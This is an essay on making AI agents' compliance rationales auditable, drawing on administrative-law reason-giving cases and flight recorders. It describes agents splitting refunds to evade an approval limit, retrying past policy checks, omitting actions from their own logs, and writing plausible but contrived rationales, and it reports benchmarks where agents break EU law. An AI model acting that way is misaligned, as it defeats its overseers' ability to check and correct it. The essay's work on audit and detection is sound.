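# Designing AI compliance rationales so they can be audited after the fact

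## What a compliance rationale is and what an audit needs

A compliance rationale is a short statement that an AI agent writes when it acts under rules, naming the rule that applied and giving its reason for thinking the rule permitted the action. The operator keeps the statement so that someone who was not there, such as an internal auditor or a regulator, can later check whether the agent followed the rule. Other fields have long kept similar records: officials write reasons for their decisions, aircraft carry flight recorders, and brokers record their trades. The practice is still young for AI agents. Standards bodies were still drafting guidance on agent logs in September 2026, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the drafts did not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

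An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its centre, that can take actions as well as produce text. It acts through tool calls. A tool call names a tool, such as "send e-mail" or "run SQL query", and supplies the arguments, such as the recipient or the query (Shaw, 2026, *No Decision Without a Record*). The software that runs the agent is its harness, which passes the model's calls to the tools, returns the results and usually writes the log. Whoever operates the harness therefore helps produce the evidence. For that reason, Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party and looks for an independent record of the same events that neither of them controls, such as a bank's statement of outgoing payments.

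### Four accounts of one refund

In a constructed example, a shop lets an agent handle refunds, and its one rule is that a manager must approve any refund above $500. The agent pays two refunds on the same order, seven minutes apart, and no manager approves either.

| | First refund | Second refund |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02 | 10:09 |
| Order | 4417 | 4417 |
| Amount | $300 | $300 |
| Agent's rationale | "Under $500, so no approval required." | "Under $500, so no approval required." |

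Four texts about these payments could exist, and people often confuse them. The action record is the log entry of what the agent did. It lists the refund tool, order number, amount, result and time, but need not mention any rule.

The reasoning trace is the text the model produced while working towards the payment. If it contains a sentence like "600 would go to a manager, two payments of 300 would not", the auditor's work is nearly done. But a trace may not reflect what drove the action, so the absence of such a sentence does little to show that the model complied.

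The compliance rationale is the last row of the table. The agent wrote it for the record when it acted, to explain how it handled a named limit. A self-report comes later, when somebody asks the model whether it followed the refund policy and the model writes a new answer. OpenAI has trained models to give such reports, which it calls confessions.

The literature does not always use these terms this way. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous agents, uses "reasoning traces" to mean what are really compliance rationales. Each one contains the agent's name, its intended action, the rules it retrieved, its reasoning about whether they permit the action, the decision and an identifier. In one scenario, a forecasting agent plans to read a store's sales figures. It retrieves three rules, reasons that the request only reads data and has no irreversible effect, and decides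 to proceed. The system then stores all this in a log that allows new entries but no deletions. The result is useful, but it is a document the agent wrote, not a recording of how the model reached its decision.

In the shop example, each refund passes on its own because $300 is less than $500, and each rationale is true. Together, the refunds paid out $600 on one order without a manager's approval. This may be a split payment, in which someone divides one payment to stay under a limit. It may equally be innocent, if the customer returned two $300 items and mentioned the second one late. The second refund also complied with the wording of the rule if the limit applies to each payment, but violated it if the limit applies to the total for each order. An auditor therefore needs the order number on both entries, the customer's messages, and the text of the rule as it stood that morning, none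 of which the rationales include.

### Rules that fields can settle and rules that need judgment

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. A log can look complete and still lack the evidence for any one of these. In the paper's simplest example, a log lists every database call but omits the queries and the returned data, so the auditor cannot reconstruct any of the actions. In another example, an agent tries to send an e-mail, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log records only the e-mail that was sent, the auditor cannot tell whether the first version passed or the agent kept trying until one did.

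Their formal work covers rules that a machine can check from a record's fields, such as an amount, a recipient or an approval number. One example is a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval from the user. Nian and colleagues show that if a field that a rule requires is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the verdict is undecidable, meaning that the surviving records fit both compliance and violation. Logging the other fields in more detail does not help. A shop that limits the total refunded on each order could log ten million refunds in detail, but without the order numbers it could not check any of them against the limit.

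Other rules have no such field. Nian and colleagues give the example that an agent "should not disclose information that could identify the customer", and leave such rules as an open problem. Suppose the refund agent writes to a courier about "the dentist on Mill Lane who ordered the red piano". The message contains no name, address or account number. Whether it identifies the customer depends on how many dentists live on Mill Lane and what the courier already knows.

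For the $500 limit, an auditor can redo the comparison from the amount, so the compliance rationale adds only which rule the agent was applying. That is still useful, because an agent that never mentions the rule may never have looked it up. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the record of each decision includes the specific policy clauses that produced it, so whoever wrote the policy can trace a disputed decision to the clause responsible. For the rule about identifying customers, the rationale may be the only record of how the agent interpreted the rule and which facts it weighed. Unfortunately, a plausible rationale is also easiest to write and hardest to refute for a rule like this.

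### What a hash chain protects

An auditor also has to know that nobody has changed the record since. The usual tool is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and altering a single character of the text gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain each fingerprint covers the new entry together with the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, hᵢ is the fingerprint stored with the entry, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If somebody changes the amount in entry 5, its stored fingerprint no longer matches. If the forger replaces that fingerprint too, entry 6 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. A forger with full control of the log could recompute everything from entry 5 onwards, so a careful operator deposits a recent fingerprint with an outside party. Nian and colleagues point out that signing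 or sealing a log afterwards doesn't prove that it was unchanged before then.

A hash chain exposes edits, but not entries that were never written or the loss of the newest entries. Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain still verifies because it is simply shorter, and there is no record of the refund.

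Shaw then produced this outcome on purpose. The system he tested checks each tool call against a policy and records the decision. In one set-up, he let the database confirm a write before the data had reached the disk, and crashed it in each of five runs. The crashes destroyed seven decisions that the client software had already received, yet every chain still verified. With the normal set-up, which answers only after the write is safe, he injected 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests and found no returned decision missing. He tested only one product on one laptop, so the result shows that the design can work but is little evidence of how other systems behave. The opposite error also occurred when 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline, so an entry marked "allowed" does not prove that the refund went out.

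A crash can leave an action out of the log by accident, but an operator, or an agent with access to its own log, might also omit one deliberately. Zhao proves that a log cannot establish its own completeness by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent took only the actions in its log, and in the other it also took a forbidden action and omitted it. The log, the signatures and the chain are identical in both, so examining them cannot reveal which history occurred. Only an outside record can do that. In the shop's case, the bank statement would show the second $300 whether or not the agent logged it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. A chain also doesn't improve the quality of its entries, so it would preserve the two refund rationales exactly as they were written.

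### Who wants such records

Part of the demand comes from lawyers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, to refuse illegal acts even when their principals order them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law when doing so is advantageous. The paper expects that catching henchmen afterwards will be difficult or costly in many settings, more so as agents become better at deception, and it calls for tests before deployment for the most dangerous uses. It leaves open how anyone could know that an agent made a good-faith effort to follow the law rather than "merely offering a defense or rationalization". A stored rationale raises the same difficulty. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter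 and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for wanting one anyway, which is that understanding why an agent decided as it did is critical for assigning liability and for contesting the decision.

Others want evidence about the rules developers write for themselves. A model specification is a developer's description of how its models should behave. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that publishing a specification does little good unless outsiders can see whether the models follow it, since a developer could respond to public criticism by changing the document but not the model. He asks developers to publish test results for each behaviour, regular results after release, and a list of serious violations.

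Some of this evidence exists. *SpecEval* (2025) reports what it calls the first systematic audit of models against their own developers' specifications. The highest scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% on Anthropic's specification. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models on 596 short conversations and used another model to grade them. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The published set covers everyday text conversations and excludes agents that use tools.

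*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* is a tougher test. It breaks Anthropic's specification into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, then puts models under pressure over several turns. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that violation rates fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Rarer violations are better for users, but they mean auditors have to read more records to find one.

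The figures look much worse when an agent's task conflicts with the law. Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, runs a public test called LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents). It places a model in a simulated business with e-mail, customer records and a telephone, and gives it a job that it cannot complete as instructed without breaking the EU's AI Act or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In one scenario, an assistant has to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A panel of AI judges reads the whole transcript and decides whether the agent took the prohibited action.

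In a 2026 follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the foundation told the agents which jurisdiction they were in, ordered them to obey EU law, and gave them the statutes with worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose only from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. Commenters objected, fairly, that the deployer in these scenarios asks for the illegal act and forbids it in the same prompt, so the test does not show agents breaking the law of their own accord. Another commenter reasonably thought such a prompt realistic enough, since a legal department might order the agent to obey EU law while a marketing department asks it to break that law. The deployer also risks fines, which Aithos puts at up to €35 million or 7% of turnover under the AI Act.

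If written instructions leave that many breaches, someone has to find them afterwards. LARA's judges had the complete transcript of every run, but a company's auditor has only what the company chose to write down and has not yet deleted. The two refunds on order 4417 show why this matters. The first question is contents, meaning which fields and what sort of rationale would let a reader connect the two payments and judge whether they were really a single refund. Another is retention. If the later refund had come five weeks after the earlier one, and the shop deleted its logs after thirty days, nobody could have compared the two records. The last is detection, or whether a reviewer who was not there would notice anything wrong even with both records intact and complete.

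## Reasons for government decisions

In many countries, an official who refuses somebody housing, grants planning permission or repeals a safety rule must explain the decision in writing. Lawyers call this the duty to give reasons. The explanation helps the person affected decide whether to appeal, and it gives a court something to check. A judge who hears an appeal is in much the same position as the auditor of the refund agent. She did not see the decision being made, she usually knows less about the subject than the official, and her main evidence is a text the official wrote to justify himself.

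Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", but a judge must not substitute her own judgment for the agency's. She may therefore uphold a decision she thinks is foolish because the agency explained it properly, or send back one she thinks is sensible because the agency gave a bad reason.

### Reasons must date from the decision

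The American rule on timing comes from a dispute over shares. In the late 1930s the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, were seeking approval for its reorganisation from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Meanwhile they bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. The shares would have a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The SEC refused to let the managers convert these shares as other shareholders could, and made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest.

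The SEC's only ground for this was that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way, and it said it was just applying their rule. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court went through the cases that the SEC had relied on and found no such rule. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the SEC knew from long experience how much power that gives them. The Court accepted that the SEC might have made a rule on that basis, but the SEC had not done so. Judges had to assess the order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

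American courts hold agencies more strictly to their stated reasons than they hold Congress or lower courts. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts regularly uphold Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated, and may uphold a lower court's judgment even if that court reasoned wrongly. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court explained that Congress had entrusted the policy choice to the SEC. If judges supplied the missing reason, they would be making a choice that the SEC had the authority to make but had not made.

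Justice Black, who dissented with two colleagues, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear and that the Court was merely asking it to "use more words". He had a point in this case, since the SEC reconsidered and ruled against the managers again, and the US Supreme Court upheld the result in 1947. His complaint does not hold for every case, though. In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that after courts sent decisions back to federal agencies, the challengers obtained major changes about 40% of the time. Courts send decisions back for many kinds of errors, so the figure does not isolate the effect of bad reasons, but it suggests that agencies often do more than rewrite the explanation.

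The dispute over DACA raised the question of whether the head of an agency, rather than its lawyers, can offer new reasons for a decision. The programme let some 700,000 people who had entered the United States illegally as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it on the single ground that it was unlawful, as the Attorney General had advised. A trial judge found this explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then wrote a second memo repeating that the programme was unlawful. She added that it was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons for ending it, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law.

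In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court's majority said that an agency whose reasons a court finds inadequate can explain more fully the reasons it had at the time. Alternatively, it can make a new decision for new reasons, following the procedure that a new decision requires. Secretary Nielsen had expressly left in place Acting Secretary Duke's decision to end the DACA programme. She could therefore elaborate on Duke's reason, that the programme was unlawful, but could not add new ones, so the majority disregarded her other reasons.

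Justice Kavanaugh objected that the ban on late reasons restricts what lawyers may argue, not what agencies may do, and that making Nielsen issue the same decision again would be an empty formality. Chief Justice Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Nielsen wrote nine months after Duke, when three courts had identified flaws in the original explanation, so she knew which flaws to address. A model that writes a self-report is in a similar position, because the auditor's question often reveals which rule the auditor has in mind.

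English courts also refuse replacement reasons, though they leave some room for clarification. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a man who had moved from Greece applied to the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply and refused him. When he went to court, the council said in an affidavit that the real reason was that he had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not admit evidence that gave wholly different reasons from those in the council's decision letter, and held that he was entitled to have the decision quashed.

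Later evidence can still be admissible if it clarifies what the official originally wrote. But clarification is hard to tell from replacement, because a clever second explanation changes how one reads the first. In *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014), a planning inspector had supplied a witness statement about his own decision, and the judge warned against a "backdoor second decision letter". He added that, if such statements were admissible at all, a court would first have to work out what the original letter meant without the statement. An auditor could sensibly write down what an agent's compliance rationale means before reading the agent's self-report.

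### Which issues the reasons must cover

A reason given at the time of a decision can still leave out the consideration that mattered. In 1977 the US government required carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves (automatic belts), in stages starting with the 1982 models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected about 60% of cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and drivers could detach most of these belts once and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion, and repealed it.

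In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983), all nine judges of the US Supreme Court faulted NHTSA for not writing a single sentence about requiring airbags. That was the obvious response, because the agency had made a case against detachable belts but still believed that airbags worked. The carmakers' side offered reasons in court for not requiring airbags, such as problems with them in small cars, but these came too late, as the SEC's had in *Chenery*.

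The judgment set out a test that the Court was still applying in 2020. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision normally fails if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
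- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

The US Supreme Court will still uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can follow the agency's reasoning, and an agency does not have to discuss every conceivable alternative. NHTSA had to discuss airbags because the rule it was repealing already provided for them.

The judges disagreed about the detachable belts. NHTSA had written that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in seatbelt use. Five judges found this inadequate because NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A driver who wears a belt only occasionally might attach an automatic one once, and it would then keep working until somebody detached it. The other four thought the explanation adequate, "while by no means a model". Reading the same document, all nine judges noticed a missing reason, but they split over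 a weak one. Auditors of compliance rationales should probably expect to disagree about weak reasons too.

Duke's DACA memo had a gap much like NHTSA's. The programme protected people from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and benefits such as Social Security. The legal objection that Duke relied on concerned only the benefits, yet she ended the protection too, without giving a reason. She also did not consider that people had enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes relying on the programme. The US Supreme Court did not tell the department how much weight to give this reliance. The department might have decided that it was unjustified, but it had to address the question.

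Reasons do not have to be long, however. Linda Porter lived on a site in South Bucks without planning permission, which the council refused to grant. A planning inspector granted it because of her very special circumstances, but the Court of Appeal found his reasons insufficient because it thought he had overlooked that she was there unlawfully. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored her permission in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Building's *South Bucks DC v Porter (No 2)* summarises the guidance that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand why the official decided as he did and what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief, and the detail they need depends on the issues.

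Nobody had disputed that Porter's occupation was unlawful, and the circumstances in her favour did not depend on how long she had lived there. According to Estates Gazette, the inspector therefore did not need to mention the unlawfulness, and his silence did not show that he had forgotten it.

This approach depends on a dispute. By the time an inspector writes, the council and the applicant have told him what they disagree about, and a reader can compare his letter with their arguments. When the agent paid a second refund on order 4417, nobody had told it that the refund was improper. For its rationale to cover the main issue, whoever writes the refund policy has to name that issue in advance, for instance by requiring the agent to state whether it has already refunded anything on the same order. A reader could then see that "Under $500, so no approval required" was incomplete, much as NHTSA's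 statement was incomplete because it didn't discuss airbags.

### The census question

In all these American cases, a judge could find the fault by comparing the official's reasons with the law or with the policy the official was abandoning. An invented reason is harder to catch because it can be complete, relevant and well argued.

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He wrote in a memo that the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which among other things forbids diluting the influence of minority voters. Courts applying that ban need to know how many citizens of voting age live in a district. The existing survey had wide margins of error and did not report figures for census blocks, the small areas from which officials build districts.

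The Census Bureau warned Ross that the citizenship question would discourage some noncitizens from replying, and recommended using other agencies' records instead. Ross answered that those records were missing for more than 10% of the population, and decided to use both the records and the question. He also told Congress under oath that he had acted "solely" in response to the Justice Department's request, as WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports.

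Judged only as an explanation, the memo was good enough. In the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five judges held that Ross had examined the options, weighed the risk of fewer replies, and made a reasonable decision and explained it reasonably. A different five held that the Voting Rights Act reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. Chief Justice Roberts, the only judge in both majorities, thought the memo gave an adequate reason that was not Ross's own, and he could not have learned from the memo that it wasn't.

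He learned this from papers that the government had not at first handed over. The official record of the decision, which the government filed in June 2018, contained the Justice Department's letter and several Census Bureau analyses, all consistent with the memo. Shortly afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a second memo to give "further background". In it he disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017, and that his side had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request.

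The challengers argued that the file must therefore be incomplete. The trial judge agreed, and the parties added more than 12,000 pages of e-mails and other internal material. He also let the challengers question several officials, although the Supreme Court blocked them from questioning Ross. The judge later found that the added pages alone were enough to show that the reason was a pretext.

Ross's late account could not have replaced his original reason, but it prompted the challengers to investigate. A self-report may likewise give an auditor a lead to follow up in other records.

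| | Ross's memo of March 2018 | E-mails, internal papers and testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The Justice Department asked for the question | Ross took his first steps about a week after taking office, and his staff later looked for a department willing to ask |
| Purpose | Enforcing the Voting Rights Act | Nothing about that Act in the early stages; his policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and saw his own task as to "find the best rationale" |
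| Other departments | No other request mentioned | The policy director first tried Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Act |
| The request | A formal letter setting out the Justice Department's needs | Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter, after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself |
| Need for the data | The question would give the most complete and accurate data | After sending the letter, the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting the data |

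Roberts found no single step in this history improper. A new minister may arrive with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. He may also have unstated political motives, and courts will not overturn a decision merely because he had other reasons besides the one he stated. But Ross had stated only one reason, and the evidence showed that it had played an insignificant part in his decision. The US Supreme Court never established the real reason, which the trial judge had called "unknown", but both courts still rejected the official one.

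Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point, wrote that the Court had for the first time struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He argued that opponents of any major decision can allege bad faith, and that courts would face endless demands for documents. The majority shared some of this worry. Judges normally look only at the official record and the explanation given at the time, and they need a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before inquiring into what officials were thinking. Roberts added that courts should rarely review such an extensive record of this kind of decision. The case is therefore weak evidence that courts often catch invented reasons, since most officials' e-mails never reach a judge.

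The case does show which records are worth keeping. Ross's staff left a written trail because they wanted another department to make the request, which meant writing to people outside their own office. An AI agent that works alone has no such correspondence, but a log that includes its failed attempts can provide similar evidence. For example, the log could show that the agent asked a second manager to approve a refund after the first had refused.

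How long records are kept also matters. The search began about a year before Ross announced his decision, and well over a year before the challengers obtained the e-mails. If the department had kept the memo and its supporting analyses but deleted routine messages after 90 days, the court would have had an orderly file and a reason that five of its members considered reasonable.

### When a machine writes the reasons

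These rules were developed for human officials, but some administrative lawyers think they can apply to machines without much change. In Denmark, for example, a parent who stays at home to care for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness can claim compensation for lost earnings. If the authority refuses, it has to explain why this child's illness does not qualify. The parent needs to know the facts, the rule and how the authority connected them. On this view, a printout of an algorithm's internal weights would be no more use to the parent than a scan of the caseworker's brain. The authority may use standard phrases as long as it ties them to the particular case, and it remains responsible for the letter whether a person or a machine drafted it.

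The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to private companies in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

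An explanation of that sort has an advantage over Ross's memo because an auditor can test it. If a company tells a customer that she would have passed with an income €3,000 higher, the auditor can change the income and rerun the check to see whether she passes. The auditor needs the exact version of the model and the data that went into it, so the company must have kept both.

*Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines the duty to give reasons as it applies to EU institutions when they rely on AI. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

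The sharpest objection concerns language models, which can write the letter as well as recommend the result. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system reads the hearing transcript and the documents, recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and gives its analysis. A human referee reviews the draft and signs it if he agrees. The department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

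One danger of using AI to draft decisions is simple error. Pasquale cites two US federal judges whose staff used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. A reader with the statute and the transcript can find such errors, but in Nevada they may be hard to undo, because a court reviewing a benefits decision cannot replace the referee's judgment of the facts with its own.

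Pasquale's deeper objection would apply even to a flawless draft. He argues that a legal decision should reflect somebody's actual engagement with the case, and that a model predicting the next word supplies only the appearance of it. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The law required a minister to consider people's representations, and he had relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to know what the representations said and form his own view of them. Pasquale accepts automation for simple matters with little at stake, such as a fishing licence or a driver filmed passing a red light, provided that people can appeal to a human.

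Overworked officials signed drafts they had barely read long before language models existed, as Pasquale concedes and defenders of the existing standard could point out. An official who signs a clerk's memo can at least ask the clerk what persuaded him, but a model asked the same question only generates more text, which may not reflect what produced its draft.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people had to justify their judgments to others. People tended to think more carefully and self-critically if they learned of this before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. If they had already committed themselves, they mostly looked for ways to defend what they had done. This gives some support to the idea that a duty to give reasons can improve decisions, but only if the official is still undecided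 when he starts to work out his reasons. A referee who opens a finished draft with a recommendation at the top sees the conclusion before he has worked out any reasons.

Pasquale mentions a proposal by the law professor Adam Samaha for "thoughtfulness audits", which would check afterwards whether a decision-maker had thought about a case. Samaha himself doubts that auditors could reliably define or verify rubber-stamping. Australian judges have identified it at least once, based on how long a minister spent on his decisions. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister had cancelled two men's visas and signed statements that he had considered their cases. The papers ran to more than 700 pages, and the evidence showed that he had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases. The court concluded that he could not have given them the consideration that the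 law required.

Nevada could keep comparable evidence by recording when each referee opens the transcript, how long he spends on it and what he changes in the draft. The state's own procedure may distort the record of changes, because a referee who disagrees with the system has to revise the document and the department then investigates the discrepancy, while a referee who agrees only has to sign.

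## Flight recorders and accident investigations

Aircraft record events automatically, without depending on anyone to explain their actions. When a pilot shuts down an engine, the aircraft stores the movement of the switch, and a microphone picks up anything the pilot says. Investigators therefore rarely face the problem in the census case, where an official had written a polished explanation for outsiders. Instead, the record contains no explanation, and they have to work out the reasons themselves.

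### What the recorders store

An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, though some newer aircraft combine the two in one box. The data recorder stores readings from sensors, controls and switches. US rules require at least 88 of these readings on a modern airliner, including altitude, airspeed, heading and engine thrust. Some recorders store more than a thousand. The aircraft samples altitude once a second, but vertical acceleration eight times a second because it can change much faster.

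The voice recorder stores conversation, radio calls and background noise. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that engine sounds, warnings and clicks help investigators work out engine speed, system failures and the time of each event.

| | Flight data recorder | Cockpit voice recorder |
|---|---|---|
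| Minimum length under US rules | 25 hours | 2 hours, rising to 25 |
| Who writes it | The aircraft's systems, automatically | Cockpit microphones, automatically |
| Who holds it | The airline, until investigators collect it | The airline, until investigators collect it |
| Who reads it | Investigators after an accident; airlines also analyse copies of flight data routinely | Investigators after an accident |

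In the United States the investigators usually come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend safety rules but cannot make them. If the NTSB doesn't take part, the FAA may collect the recorder. Either way, the investigators are not examining a record of their own conduct.

Pilots can cut power to the recorders, often for a good reason, such as saving the sound after an incident. But in 1997 the voice recorder on SilkAir flight 185 stopped over Indonesia. The data recorder stopped about six minutes later, shortly before the aircraft dived into a river, killing all 104 people on board. American investigators thought somebody had probably disconnected the recorders on purpose, while the Indonesian agency in charge could not determine the cause. An AI agent that can switch off its own log poses the same problem, and an auditor would at least want the log to show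 when recording stopped.

### The two-hour loop

A voice recorder overwrites its oldest audio once its memory is full. This does little harm after a major crash, because the aircraft loses power and the recorder stops with the last two hours intact. After a less serious accident the power stays on, and the recorder keeps running until somebody stops it.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. Nobody pulled the cockpit voice recorder's circuit breaker (Los Angeles Times, 2024), and the recorder retained nothing from the flight. A maintenance team went to fetch it, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said this was "right at about the two-hour mark" (Cyprus Mail, *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder*, 2024).

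Investigators found the cause anyway, because it lay in a factory and not in the cockpit. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that workers had opened the plug during a repair and closed it without the bolts that hold it in place. Boeing's procedures required a record of this work, but Boeing could not find one, and its security cameras kept footage for only 30 days. A photograph that Boeing employees had exchanged by text message showed the closed plug with bolts missing, though it was not taken to help investigators.

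Short recording loops are a bigger problem for near misses, because people may not realise for some time that they need the recording. In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway beside it. The aircraft descended to 100 feet and flew over two others on the taxiway before climbing away. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious this was, the recorder had erased its recording of the approach. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots had made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

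A 2018 NTSB report listed 14 events from 2003 onwards in which the recorder had erased the cockpit audio. In January 2024 the board told the Department of Transportation that erased audio had hampered at least 14 more investigations since that report. The problem clearly recurs, but these counts don't measure how often the missing audio would have changed a finding, and they come from the body that was asking for longer recordings.

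Technology had long since stopped being the reason for the limit. The first voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and the FAA now says that modern recorders can easily hold 25 hours. It estimates that a 25-hour unit costs between almost nothing and about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built after 1 January 2021, and the European Union has a similar rule.

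The United States has followed in stages. Congress passed a law in May 2024, and the FAA's own rule took effect on 2 February 2026. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026) fixed typographical and formatting errors in May but left the policy alone. The position is now as follows:

- Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must have a 25-hour recorder.
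- Heavier aircraft with fewer than 30 seats must have one if built from February 2027, and lighter aircraft if built from February 2029, where existing rules already require a voice recorder.
- Airlines must fit one to their older airliners by May 2030. This duty comes from the 2024 law, since the FAA left older aircraft out of its rule. It estimated that new recorders for the whole existing fleet would cost about $582 million.

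A 25-hour loop is still short for an event that nobody reports promptly. The voice recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power, so on an airliner powered for 16 hours a day, the loop lasts about a day and a half. That would probably have saved the San Francisco recording, but it would not help a shop that discovers a suspicious refund five weeks later.

### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787 bound for London crashed into a medical college hostel less than a minute after leaving Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The aircraft had two combined recorders, one at each end. The rear one was too badly damaged for investigators to download in the usual way, but they recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio from the front one.

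The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), from India's accident investigators, sets out the sequence. The times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft lifts off |
| 08:08:42 | It reaches 180 knots; immediately afterwards both engines' fuel switches move from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| No time given | One pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel; the other replies that he did not |
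| 08:08:47 | An emergency turbine starts to supply hydraulic power |
| 08:08:52 | The first engine's switch returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The second engine's switch returns to RUN |
| 08:09:05 | A pilot transmits a Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

Investigators learned some things from the recorder data that they could not learn from the wreckage. The data showed that the thrust levers had stayed at take-off thrust until impact, although investigators found them near idle, which might suggest that the pilots had reduced power. Other records supported parts of the sequence, as airport cameras filmed the emergency turbine deploying and air traffic control separately recorded the Mayday.

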